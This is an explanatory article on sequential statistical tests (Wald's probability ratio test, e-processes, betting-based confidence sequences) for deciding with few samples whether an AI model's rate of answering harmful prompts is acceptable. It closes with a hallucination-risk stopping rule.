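The distance between the acceptable and unacceptable rates affects the cost far more than the error levels do. With both errors at 5% or less, separating a rate of 1% from 10% takes 61 samples. Separating it from 5% takes 181, from 4% takes 261, from 3% takes 521 and from 2% takes about 1,570. An approximate formula shows why:

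n ≈ [1.645 · (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The number 1.645 corresponds to an error of 5%. Because the gap between the rates is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, halving the gap would quadruple n if nothing else changed. In practice n rises a little less, because lowering p₁ also reduces the random variation in the count. Lowering the unacceptable rate from 3% to 2% halves the gap and triples n, and lowering it to 1.5% halves the gap again and raises n to about 5,300. The formula gives 170 samples for 1% against 5%, slightly below the exact 181, so it is accurate enough for planning a budget but not for setting the final rule.

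An evaluator should therefore think hard about the unacceptable rate before collecting any samples. Choosing 2% instead of 5% because it sounds more careful multiplies the number of samples needed by almost nine. The extra precision is useless if nobody would act differently on a rate of 2% than on a rate of 4%.

A fixed test also wastes samples when the early responses settle the result, because the evaluator still collects all 181. If five of the first ten responses are non-refusals, the model is certain to fail whatever the remaining 171 are. A model that answers a prompt half the time will give at least five non-refusals in the first ten responses 62% of the time. Taking 181 samples for each of the 876 prompts in Larsen's study would require 158,556 responses per model, nine times as many as Larsen collected. Many of those responses would go to prompts that a sequential test could have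 decided much earlier.

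## How does a sequential test reach a decision with fewer samples?

A sequential test checks the evidence after every sample and stops as soon as there is enough to decide. In the running example, this cuts the average from 181 samples to about 110 for a model with a 1% non-refusal rate, and to about 65 for a model with a 5% rate. The test needs a stopping rule designed for repeated checking, because repeating a fixed-size test after each response will raise far too many false alarms.

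### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Suppose the evaluator tests after every response whether the non-refusal rate is above 1%, and flags the model the first time the result is significant at the 5% level. Each test alone has at most a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model whose true rate is 1%, but repeated testing gives the evaluator many chances to be wrong. One non-refusal in the first five responses is enough for a flag, and so are two in the first 35 or three in the first 82. Over 181 responses, the evaluator wrongly flags this model 13.5% of the time.

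Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published the classic calculation of this effect in 1969. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the figures for two treatments that work equally well, when researchers test for a difference at regular intervals and the measurements follow a normal distribution:

| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
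| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| No limit | 100% |

The error grows more slowly with yes/no data. When a fair coin is tested for bias after every toss, the error is 5.5% after 10 tosses, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100, according to Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*. A simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reached about 26% by 150 tosses. The early figures are low because a few tosses can't produce a significant result, since even five heads in a row have a two-sided p-value of 6.25%.

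The error tends to 1 because new data eventually outweigh the old. After 100 times as many samples, the first batch makes up only 1% of the total, and the correlation between the old test statistic and the new one is just 0.1. The evaluator therefore gets a nearly independent chance of a false positive. With no limit on sampling, there are infinitely many such chances, so a false positive eventually occurs. This can take a very long time, which is why the table still shows only 53% after 1,000 tests.

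### From inspecting goods to Wald's test

In 1929, Dodge and Romig proposed a partial solution for factory inspectors, who would take a small sample from each batch of goods and draw a second one only if the first was inconclusive. Very good and very bad batches need little inspection, so inspectors spend most of their effort on the doubtful ones.

The general theory came out of weapons testing. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a US Navy captain, Garret Schuyler, wanted a rule, fixed in advance, for ending a firing experiment early. An experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds that a new method was clearly better or worse, while the test plan called for thousands. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman worked on the problem at Columbia University's wartime Statistical Research Group, then took it to their colleague Abraham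 Wald. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians Survivorship Bias and Sequential Analysis* (2020) recounts that Wald at first expected sequential tests to be less powerful than existing ones. Two days after their first meeting, he phoned to say that sequential tests were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. The US authorities kept the method secret during the war, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

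Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two explanations of the same data, the acceptable rate p₀ and the unacceptable rate p₁. After n samples with x non-refusals, the likelihood ratio is the probability of those labels at p₁ divided by their probability at p₀:

L = (p₁/p₀)^x · ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − x)

A ratio of 10 means that the labels are ten times as probable at the unacceptable rate. Taking logarithms turns the product into a running score:

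S = x · ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − x) · ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

The score S starts at zero, rises with each non-refusal and falls with each refusal. The evaluator flags the model if S reaches an upper boundary, clears it if S reaches a lower boundary, and otherwise draws another sample.

A short argument gives the boundaries. Suppose the evaluator flags when L reaches B or more. Every sequence of labels that ends in a flag is then at least B times as probable at p₁ as at p₀. Adding up all these sequences gives the total probability of a flag, which is 1 − β at p₁ and α at p₀. So 1 − β ≥ Bα, and B can be at most (1 − β)/α. If the evaluator clears when L falls to A or less, the same reasoning gives β ≤ A(1 − α). Wald treated both inequalities as equalities, which puts the boundaries for S at

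ln((1 − β)/α) for flagging, and ln(β/(1 − α)) for clearing.

The argument doesn't depend on the number of samples, so the evaluator can check after every response without exceeding the stated error levels. But the argument does require a fixed rule. The error levels no longer hold if the evaluator moves the boundaries after seeing the score, or stops for some other reason and treats the nearer boundary as the answer.

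### The test on the running example

When the test compares non-refusal rates of 1% and 5%, each non-refusal adds ln 5 = 1.609 to the score and each refusal subtracts 0.0412. With both error rates set at 5%, the test stops when the score reaches ln 19 = 2.944 or −2.944. One non-refusal cancels about 39 refusals because non-refusals are five times as common at the higher rate, while refusals are almost equally common at both.

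The evaluator doesn't have to calculate a score during the test. As Armitage, in *Sequential Analysis*, explains, the boundaries become two parallel lines if one plots the number of non-refusals against the number of samples. Here the lines are 0.025n + 1.78 for flagging and 0.025n − 1.78 for clearing, so a short table can replace the formula:

| Non-refusals so far | Flag if the latest came by sample | Otherwise clear at sample |
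|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |
| 5 | 128 | 272 |

The evaluator clears the model if the first 72 samples are all refusals, and each non-refusal delays clearance by 40 samples. Two non-refusals in the first eight samples lead the evaluator to flag the model. A model with a 1% non-refusal rate refuses all 72 times almost half the time. If the rate is 5%, the evaluator flags the model within 48 samples 44% of the time. If the model answers the prompt half the time, the test takes about four samples on average.

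Wald also showed how to estimate the average number of samples. At a rate of 1%, the score changes by 0.01 × 1.609 − 0.99 × 0.0412 = −0.0247 per sample on average. If the test has its intended error rates and stops exactly on a boundary, the final score is −2.944 in 95% of runs and +2.944 in the other 5%, for an average of −2.65. Dividing −2.65 by −0.0247 gives about 107 samples. At a rate of 5%, the score rises by 0.0413 per sample on average, and the same calculation gives about 64.

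The test takes longest when the true rate is between the two. At about 2.5%, the upward and downward steps balance, and the score reaches a boundary only through random fluctuation. Wald's approximation for this case divides the square of 2.944 by the variance of a single step, 0.0664, which gives 131 samples.

Stricter error levels require comparatively few extra samples when the true rate is one of the two in the test. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the average number of samples is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average gain per sample. Cutting both errors from 5% to 1% moves the boundaries only from 2.944 to 4.595, so the average sample counts rise by about 70%.

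### What overshoot does to the figures

The score usually passes a boundary by some amount, which statisticians call overshoot. A refusal moves the score by only 0.04, so overshoot at the lower boundary is small, but a non-refusal moves it by 1.6 and can carry it well past the upper boundary. For example, two non-refusals in the first two samples bring the score to 3.22, past the upper boundary of 2.944.

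Overshoot means that the evaluator collects more evidence for a flag than the error level requires. Adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a decision gives a false alarm probability of 2.9%, well below the intended 5%, while false clearance stays at 5.0%. The extra strictness costs samples, and Wald's approximations leave this cost out. One remedy is to lower the flagging boundary until the false alarm probability is back near 5%. With a boundary of 2.45 instead of 2.944, both errors come out at 4.9%:

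| True rate | Wald's approximation | Actual average, flag at 2.944 | Actual average, flag at 2.45 | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 113 | 108 | 181 |
| 2.5% | 131 | 158 | 135 | 181 |
| 5% | 64 | 79 | 66 | 181 |

Wald's figures are therefore too low for the boundaries he proposed, but close to the figures for a properly adjusted test. The correction matters most for bad models, because most of their runs end at the upper boundary.

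The error rates fall below their intended levels in this example, but they don't always. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that Wald's boundaries guarantee only that the two actual error rates add up to no more than α + β. One of them can exceed its level, up to α/(1 − β) for false alarms and β/(1 − α) for false clearances. With both levels set at 5%, that ceiling is 5.3%, so the possible excess is small. Using ln(1/α) and ln β as the boundaries keeps each error rate within its level. Here those boundaries are ±2.996, and a clean run has to last 73 refusals instead of 72.

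These safer boundaries still waste samples through overshoot. Fischer and Ramdas reduce the waste by multiplying the likelihood ratio by an extra factor at each step. They use the largest factor that preserves the error guarantee when any excess over the boundary is cut off. Their test never stops later than the one with the safer boundaries, and it needed fewer samples than Wald's approximate version in all their simulations. For a single yes/no test like this one, it is simpler to calculate the exact errors and adjust the boundary. Their method is more useful when that calculation is difficult.

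### The best possible test, at two rates

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that a sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest samples on average, at both of the rates it compares (p₀ and p₁), among all sequential or fixed-size tests whose error probabilities are no larger than its own. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this result "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected a test to save samples at one rate by using more at the other.

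The theorem applies to the errors a test actually has, so it doesn't rule out the improvement from lowering the flagging boundary. With Wald's boundaries, the test in the running example is the best available for errors of 2.9% and 5.0%, but not for an evaluator who would accept 5% for both.

A more serious limit is that the theorem covers only the two named rates, and a real model's rate will almost never be exactly 1% or 5%. The test is usually even quicker outside that range, but between the two rates it can take more samples on average than a fixed test, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*. That doesn't happen in the running example with 5% errors. But if the evaluator sets both errors at 1%, a test with Wald's boundaries takes about 360 samples on average at a true rate of 2.5%, while a fixed plan takes 344.

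The Kiefer–Weiss problem is to find the test that needs the fewest samples on average when the true refusal rate is the worst case for that test. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) compares tests for distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 50%, with both error rates at 5%. In the worst case, Wald's approximate boundaries need 56.9 samples on average, the same boundaries adjusted for overshoot need 50.8, and a Kiefer–Weiss test needs 45.2. Kiefer–Weiss tests used to require heavy computation, but *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov, 2021) provides a program that calculates them for yes/no data. An evaluator who expects many refusal rates to fall between the acceptable and unacceptable ones has good reason to use it.

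### Long runs, caps and biased estimates

A single run can also take much longer than the average. A sequential probability ratio test ends with probability 1, but it has no maximum length. With the boundaries at ±2.944, it exceeds the fixed plan's 181 samples in 13% of runs when the rate is 1%, 32% when it is 2.5% and 8% when it is 5%. At 2.5%, about one run in 20 takes more than 400 samples. A US military handbook, quoted by Wojton and colleagues, therefore advises testers to plan for the longest run they will allow, not the expected one.

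Setting a maximum number of samples changes the test's error rates. Suppose the evaluator stops at 181 samples if the test hasn't decided by then, and clears the model if it has produced four or fewer non-refusals. The false alarm probability rises from 2.9% to 4.3%, and the false clearance probability rises from 5.0% to 6.8%. False clearance now exceeds the 5% limit, although the fixed plan stays within it with the same sample size and cut-off. This happens because the capped test sometimes stops early and clears a model that would have failed the fixed test if sampling had continued. An evaluator who needs a cap should build it into the design and recalculate the boundaries. Armitage notes that tests designed this way can be only slightly less efficient than uncapped tests at the two named rates, and more efficient between them.

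Early stopping also distorts the observed rate, x/n. The test always flags a model just after a non-refusal, when the observed rate is temporarily high. Two non-refusals in eight samples give an observed rate of 25%, though a model with a true rate of 5% can easily produce them. For such a model, the observed rate when the test stops averages more than 8%. If the test instead stops after 72 straight refusals, the observed rate is zero, which is too low.

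For the simpler rule of sampling until a fixed number of non-refusals has appeared, the standard correction is to replace x/n with (x − 1)/(n − 1), which is unbiased. The difference matters here because many decisions rest on only two or three non-refusals, although Armitage considers it negligible in most practical work. The correction isn't exact for Wald's test, however, because the final number of non-refusals varies. The ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't solve the problem either, because it requires n to be fixed in advance.

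## How can one check after every sample without inflating the error?

An evaluator can safely check after every response if luck alone can rarely push the measure of evidence to a high value at any point in the run. A gambler's wealth in a fair game has this property. The evaluator can use it to build a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each sample, with a chosen probability that every interval contains the true rate. The guarantee requires extra samples, and how many depends on how the gambler bets. If every response is a refusal, showing that the non-refusal rate is below 5% can take 59 samples with one way of betting and 158 with another.

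### Betting against a rate

To show that p is not 5%, the evaluator can imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each response before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 5%. A non-refusal would then come up one time in 20, so a bet on it pays 20 times the stake, while a bet on a refusal pays 1/0.95, or 1.053, times the stake. Each time, the gambler bets a share q of the wealth on a non-refusal and the rest on a refusal. A non-refusal therefore multiplies the wealth by q/0.05, and a refusal multiplies it by (1 − q)/0.95.

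If p really is 5%, the average multiplier is

0.05 · q/0.05 + 0.95 · (1 − q)/0.95 = q + (1 − q) = 1

whatever q is, so no strategy makes or loses money on average. If p is lower than 5%, a gambler who chooses a q close to the true rate will tend to get rich. With q at 1%, each refusal multiplies the wealth by 1.042 and each non-refusal cuts it to a fifth. Great wealth is then evidence that the odds were wrong, and so that p is not 5%.

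Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, write the multiplier for a hypothesis "p equals m" as 1 + λ(X − m), where X is the label of the next response and the gambler chooses λ before seeing it. For labels of 0 and 1, this is the same game with q = m + λm(1 − m). Their version also accepts any score between 0 and 1, so it covers judges that grade compliance on a scale, for which the binomial formulas fail.

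The idea dates back at least to 1939, when the French mathematician Jean Ville used betting in his thesis to bring martingales, the mathematical form of a fair game, into probability theory. Statisticians widely adopted testing by betting only after a 2021 paper by Glenn Shafer, according to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023).

### Ville's inequality

Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler can get rich by luck. If the hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with 1 has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. At δ = 5%, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts.

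To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/δ, or after n rounds if it never does. The game is fair, so the average final wealth is still 1. Wealth can't be negative, so this average is at least 1/δ times the probability of reaching 1/δ, and that probability is therefore at most δ. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it holds for a game of any length. The responses don't have to be independent, as long as each has probability m of being a non-refusal given everything that came before.

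Unlike the error of repeated significance tests, this limit doesn't grow with the number of looks.

Statisticians call a running measure with this property an e-process. Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, define it as a series of nonnegative numbers, computed from the data so far, whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis is true. A stopping time is the moment when a rule that uses only the data seen so far ends the sampling. They use e-processes to check a stream of text for a hidden statistical mark showing that a machine wrote it. Someone running this check can stop after 1,000 tokens, or when the evidence drops below 0.1, and the false alarm probability stays within its limit. The term is only a few years old, but Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace e-processes back through most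 of a century of statistics.

Wald's likelihood ratio is also an e-process. When the test compares 1% with 5%, the ratio L is the wealth of a gambler who bets on 5% at odds that would be fair if the true rate were 1%. Its reciprocal, 1/L, is the wealth of a second gambler who bets on 1% at odds that would be fair if the true rate were 5%. With the safer boundaries of ln(1/α) and ln β, Wald's test flags the model when the first gambler's wealth reaches 1/α and clears it when the second's reaches 1/β.

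An e-process can be valid but useless. For example, a gambler who always sets q equal to m keeps a wealth of 1 and never learns anything. Polson and colleagues therefore treat validity and efficiency as separate properties. They also show that an average of several e-processes is an e-process, so a gambler who is unsure what to bet can split the money between strategies.

### From wealth to an interval

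To get an interval, the evaluator plays one game for each possible rate m between 0 and 1, using the same responses in every game. Each game starts with a wealth of 1, and its odds are fair if p equals m. After every sample, the evaluator keeps only the values of m whose games still have wealth below 1/δ.

The true rate p is one of these values. The odds in its game really are fair, so the wealth reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, and the evaluator wrongly excludes p with at most that probability. No correction for the infinite number of games is necessary because only the game for the true rate can produce this error. The surviving values therefore form a confidence sequence at error level δ. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas cite a proof that this recipe can match or improve on any other way of constructing a confidence sequence.

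Darling and Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967. The definition differs from that of an ordinary confidence interval only in the position of a few words. If C_n is the interval after n samples, then

ordinary interval: for every n, P(p is in C_n) ≥ 1 − δ

confidence sequence: P(p is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes a confidence sequence as moving "for all" inside the probability statement, which means the 95% guarantee covers all sample sizes at once. If evaluators check a 95% confidence sequence after every sample, at least 95% of them will never see it miss the true rate, whereas almost all of them would see an ordinary 95% interval miss at least once if they checked for long enough.

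### What should the gambler bet?

The error guarantee holds for every betting strategy, but the number of samples needed depends heavily on the strategy. In the running example, the evaluator hopes to show that p is below 5% at δ = 5%, so the wealth in the game for m = 5% must reach 20.

The boldest strategy is to bet that p is zero. Each refusal then multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95, so the wealth passes 20 after 59 refusals. The fixed-size test also requires 59, so an unbroken run of refusals from the first sample needs no correction for repeated looks. But the first non-refusal reduces the wealth to zero, and after that the test can never exclude 5%.

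A bet that p is 1% needs 73 straight refusals to exclude 5%, and can still exclude it after a few non-refusals if more samples follow. But the evaluator has to guess the rate. If the true rate is 2%, a bet on 1% takes about 365 samples on average to exclude 5%, while a bet on 2% takes about 250. If the true rate is 3%, the bet on 1% loses money in the long run and will probably never exclude 5%. The upper end of the interval from a bet on 1% also can't fall below 1%, even if the model always refuses.

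A mixture removes the need to guess. The gambler divides the starting wealth among all possible values of q, and each portion sticks to its own q throughout. If the division follows a beta distribution with parameters a and b, the total wealth after x non-refusals in n samples is

W_n(m) = B(a + x, b + n − x) / [B(a, b) · m^x · (1 − m)^(n − x)]

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b) is the beta function. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace this mixture for yes/no data back to Ville.

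With a = b = 1, the gambler spreads the money evenly over all rates. If there are no non-refusals, the formula simplifies to

W_n(m) = 1 / [(n + 1) · (1 − m)^n]

At m = 5%, this is 19.9 after 157 refusals and 20.8 after 158, so the uniform mixture needs 158. Setting a = b = ½ puts more weight near 0 and 1 and reduces the number needed to 116.

The difference comes from the early bets. A uniform mixture is equivalent to a single gambler who sets q to (x + 1)/(n + 2) before each new response. If the model keeps refusing, the first three bets are on non-refusal rates of 50%, 33% and 25%, which are poor bets against a model that nearly always refuses. The wealth falls to 0.13 after 18 refusals and doesn't get back to 1 until the 88th. The Beta(½, ½) mixture also starts at 50%, but then goes to 25% and 17%, so it loses less early on.

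An evaluator who expects a rate near 1% but isn't sure can put half the money on 1% and spread the other half evenly. The table shows the sample at which each strategy excludes 5% as too high:

| Non-refusals so far | Bet on 0% | Bet on 1% | Half on 1%, half uniform | Beta(½, ½) mixture | Uniform mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 | 89 | 116 | 158 |
| 1 | never | 113 | 129 | 177 | 210 |
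| 2 | never | 153 | 169 | 224 | 254 |

The split needs only 16 more samples than the pure bet on 1%, and it still works when the guess is wrong. If 3% of the responses are non-refusals, it excludes 5% after about 1,700 samples, compared with about 1,400 for the Beta(½, ½) mixture. It also works quickly on a very bad model. If the first two responses are both non-refusals, it excludes 5% as too low, as does the uniform mixture.

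The number of extra samples needed to allow checking after every one therefore depends mostly on how well the evaluator can guess the refusal rate. Someone who has tested earlier versions of a model should base the guess on those results. A bad guess wastes samples but doesn't raise the error probability, provided the evaluator chooses the betting strategy before seeing the responses. The evaluator can also change the bet during the run, as long as each bet uses only earlier responses.

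### Simpler sequences and what they waste

Many published confidence sequences use formulas that are easier to calculate than a beta mixture. They can be very wasteful for refusals, because most of them start from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each score is between 0 and 1. For a fixed sample size, Hoeffding's 95% interval is

x/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Hoeffding's interval has the same width for every observed rate, so it must be wide enough for the worst case, a rate of 50%. The variance of a single response is 0.25 at that rate and 0.0099 at a rate of 1%, about 25 times smaller. Because the interval doesn't narrow at low rates, its upper end falls below 5% only after 738 straight refusals, even if the evaluator checks only once.

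The simplest way to allow repeated checks is to divide the total error probability, δ, among them. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the interval at sample n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. The calculation is easy to follow, but it gives every check its own share of δ, even though the average after 1,000 samples is almost the same as after 1,001. If δ is 5%, the share at the 100th sample is only 0.0003%. With Hoeffding's formula, this method needs about 4,200 straight refusals to exclude a non-refusal rate of 5%.

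Stitching pays for blocks of samples instead. Howard and colleagues divide the run into periods that grow geometrically, for example samples 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. They fit a straight-line boundary to each period, give each period a share of the error, and join the lines into one smooth curve. For scores between 0 and 1, a 95% version is

x/n ± 0.85 · √((ln ln(2n) + 3.84) / n)

The double logarithm grows so slowly that the interval shrinks almost as fast as an ordinary one. This is the fastest possible rate for a sequence that has to remain valid forever. But the formula still assumes the worst-case variance, and excluding 5% takes about 1,700 refusals.

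Making the width depend on the observed variance removes most of the remaining waste. Howard and colleagues also give a stitched sequence that does this, and it excludes 5% after about 300 refusals. Betting also adapts to the variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a "hedged" strategy that splits the money between betting that p is above m and betting that it is below m. The gambler bets more when the observed variance is small, up to a cap. With an even split, this strategy excludes 5% after 143 or 96 refusals, depending on which of their two suggested caps the gambler uses.

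| Method, δ = 5% | Straight refusals needed to exclude 5% |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding, error divided over every sample size | about 4,200 |
| Hoeffding-type, stitched | about 1,700 |
| Stitched, using the observed variance | about 300 |
| Uniform mixture | 158 |
| Hedged betting, lower or higher cap | 143 or 96 |
| Beta(½, ½) mixture | 116 |

Simulations support this ranking. Howard and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 100,000 observations each with a true rate of 1%, and found the Hoeffding-type sequence "far too wide". The beta mixture and a variance-adaptive sequence were much narrower. A shortcut that put the observed variance into a formula for normally distributed data produced intervals so narrow that they missed the true rate too often. An evaluator should therefore not improvise a variance correction.

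Experiments on real models show the same saving. Asiaee tested whether simplified accounts of a neural network's inner workings match the network, by changing parts of the network and comparing the results. Replacing the Hoeffding sequence with a betting sequence cut the number of samples needed to certify a match by a factor of 10 to 30. The factor was this large partly because the simplified accounts seldom disagreed with the network, so the scores varied little, as refusals by a well-trained model also do.

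Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that a betting sequence usually has no explicit formula for its width, whereas a Hoeffding-type formula gives the width in advance and so can be used to plan a budget. This drawback is minor for refusals, because the beta mixture needs only x and n, and a computer can find the two ends of the interval by trying values of m.

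Making a sequence tighter at one sample size makes it looser at others, so Howard and colleagues let the user tune it to an expected sample size. For the normal-distribution version of the mixture at the 95% level, the interval extends about 3.0 standard errors to each side at the chosen size and 3.6 at 100 times that size, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. They advise choosing a size on the low side, because the interval loosens slowly at larger sizes. Stitched sequences are eventually narrower, but in their comparison the mixture was narrower over about three orders of magnitude of sample size, a wider range than most experiments cover.

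### What the evaluator gets that Wald's test does not give

Suppose the evaluator has drawn 181 responses and four are non-refusals. The fixed plan clears the model at this point. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.6% to 5.6%, and the confidence sequence from the Beta(½, ½) mixture runs from 0.2% to 8.1%. The confidence sequence is about 1.6 times as wide, consistent with Howard and colleagues' finding that a well-chosen sequence can stay within twice the ordinary width over five orders of magnitude of sample size. Because the confidence sequence still includes 5%, the evaluator can't clear the model yet. But they can keep sampling, and if every further response is a refusal, the sequence excludes 5% at sample 305.

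Wald's test would require the evaluator to name two rates before sampling, here 1% and 5%, and would give a decision between them but no valid interval. The confidence sequence covers all rates at once, so the evaluator can use the same run to check other limits. Its upper end is 8.1%, so the evaluator can tell a colleague that the rate is below 10%, even if the colleague chose that limit after seeing the results.

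A simple rule for the running example is to clear the model once the whole interval is below 5% and flag it once the whole interval is above 1%. The rule flags a model with a true rate of 1% or less only if the interval misses that rate, and it clears a model with a true rate of 5% or more only if the interval misses that rate. Both error probabilities are therefore at most δ. When the true rate is 1% or 5%, this rule usually takes more samples than Wald's test, which needs the fewest on average at those two rates.

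An evaluator using a confidence sequence can also stop at any point, such as when money or time runs out. The current interval will still be valid, although it may be too wide to support a decision. By contrast, capping the number of samples changes the error rates of Wald's test. Howard and colleagues prove that the confidence sequence's guarantee holds even if the stopping point is chosen in hindsight. Someone could search the whole record for the most alarming interval and report that one, and the probability that it misses the true rate would still be at most δ.

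Sampling can also resume later. The beta mixture depends only on the totals x and n, so a second team can continue from the first team's counts, even if nobody had planned to. However, they have to include all the earlier responses in the counts. An evaluator who abandons an unpromising run and restarts with a wealth of 1 is playing a second game, and the chance of an error in at least one of the two games can be as high as 2δ.

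If p is constant, the evaluator may also keep only the values that lie in every interval so far, since the probability that all the intervals contain p is at least 1 − δ. This intersection can be narrower than the latest interval, with the same error guarantee. Occasionally the intersection is empty. Howard and colleagues say the likely explanation is that the rate drifted during sampling, and they recommend using the unintersected intervals in that case. For a commercial model that the developer may update without notice, an empty intersection is a useful sign that the early and late responses may have come from different systems.

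An evaluator who needs to check only a few times can do better than any of these methods by using a group-sequential design, as clinical trials do. The evaluator plans the checks in advance, say five of them, and the design sets boundaries for those checks alone. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that such designs give tighter intervals than their own method, but the designs don't allow checks after every sample.

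## When should sampling stop if the rate is near the limit or the budget is small?

Sampling should stop when the evidence supports a decision at the chosen error level, or when the remaining budget is too small to reach one. The budget often runs out first when the true rate is close to the limit, because halving the distance between them roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. An evaluator with a single limit and a finite budget therefore needs a third outcome, "undecided", in addition to "clear" and "flag".

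### How the distance to the limit sets the cost

Suppose the true non-refusal rate is p and the limit is m. A gambler who knows p, and bets on it at odds that would be fair if the rate were m, increases the logarithm of the wealth per response by an average of

D(p, m) = p · ln(p/m) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The wealth has to reach 1/δ, which takes about ln(1/δ)/D samples. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that this is the minimum for any test that eventually clears every model below the limit and has a probability of at most δ of ever clearing one at or above it. Wald's test averages slightly fewer samples, about 108 at a rate of 1%, because it is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of good models.

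When p is close to m, D is approximately (p − m)²/(2m(1 − m)), and the minimum becomes

n ≈ 2m(1 − m) · ln(1/δ) / (p − m)²

The exact formula gives these averages for δ = 5%:

| True rate | Limit | Minimum average number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 121 |
| 3% | 5% | 613 |
| 4% | 5% | 2,659 |
| 4.5% | 5% | 11,017 |
| 46% | 50% | 935 |

The same law applies to flagging. It takes about four samples to show that a model's answer rate is above 5% if the model answers half the time, and about 3,000 if it answers 6% of the time. As in the earlier tests, the error level matters much less: cutting δ from 5% to 1% increases the number of samples needed by only 54%.

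The number of samples needed normally grows with the inverse square of the distance between the rate and the limit, but it grows more slowly when both approach zero, because the variance of a single response at the limit, m(1 − m), also shrinks. Telling 46% from 50% takes nearly eight times as many samples as telling 1% from 5%, although both pairs are four percentage points apart. Dividing the second pair by five, to test 0.2% against a limit of 1%, shrinks the distance fivefold. With a constant variance, the number of samples would rise 25-fold, but it rises only about fivefold, to 622.

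In practice, evaluators don't know the true rate p, so they need more samples than they would if they knew it. Agrawal and colleagues show that as p approaches the limit, the number of samples needed grows faster than 1/D, by a factor of order ln ln(1/D). This factor grows very slowly. As p rises from 1% to 4.5%, ln ln(1/D) rises from 1.3 to 2.1, while 1/D rises about 90-fold.

### Why "undecided" has to be an outcome

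If the true rate equals the limit, a valid confidence sequence will contain the limit at every sample size with probability at least 1 − δ, so the evaluator will probably never reach a decision.

A rate slightly above or below the limit causes much the same difficulty. With a budget of 181 samples and a limit of 5%, rates of 4.9% and 5.1% produce such similar results that any procedure can clear the first at most about five percentage points more often than the second. If it clears the 5.1% model at most 5% of the time, it can clear the 4.9% model at most about 10% of the time. In the other 90% or so of runs on the 4.9% model, it must either flag an acceptable model or leave the question open. The two-rate tests of the running example avoid this by giving no guarantee between 1% and 5%.

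An evaluator can also fail to reach a decision on a model whose rate is well below the limit. Suppose the evaluator clears a model once the whole confidence sequence from the Beta(½, ½) mixture is below 5%, and gives up after 181 samples. If the model's rate is 1%, the evaluator ends undecided about 49% of the time. This falls to about 21% if the mixture instead puts half its weight on 1% and spreads the rest evenly. A good guess about the rate is therefore especially valuable when the budget is small.

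Counting undecided models as cleared would remove the protection against false clearance. Counting them as flagged would keep it, but in this example that would hold back a fifth to a half of the good models. It is usually better to look at the interval first. If it is wide, say from 0.5% to 9%, more samples are needed. If it runs from 4.3% to 5.8%, thousands more samples would settle a difference that probably shouldn't change the decision. In that case, the evaluator can decide on other grounds, such as how harmful the non-refusals are, or pass the case to a person.

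### A stopping rule for hallucinations

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, builds the third outcome into a deployed system. The harmful event here is a hallucination, a fluent but false answer. For each question, the system samples answers one at a time, an automatic checker labels them, and after n answers the rule compares the observed hallucination rate with the limit, using a margin of

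r = √( ln(2 · log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

If the observed rate plus r is at or below the limit, the rule classifies the question as feasible, and the user receives the next answer the model generates. If the observed rate minus r is above the limit, the rule classifies the question as infeasible. If neither condition is met within the budget, the question remains undecided. In the last two cases the user gets no answer.

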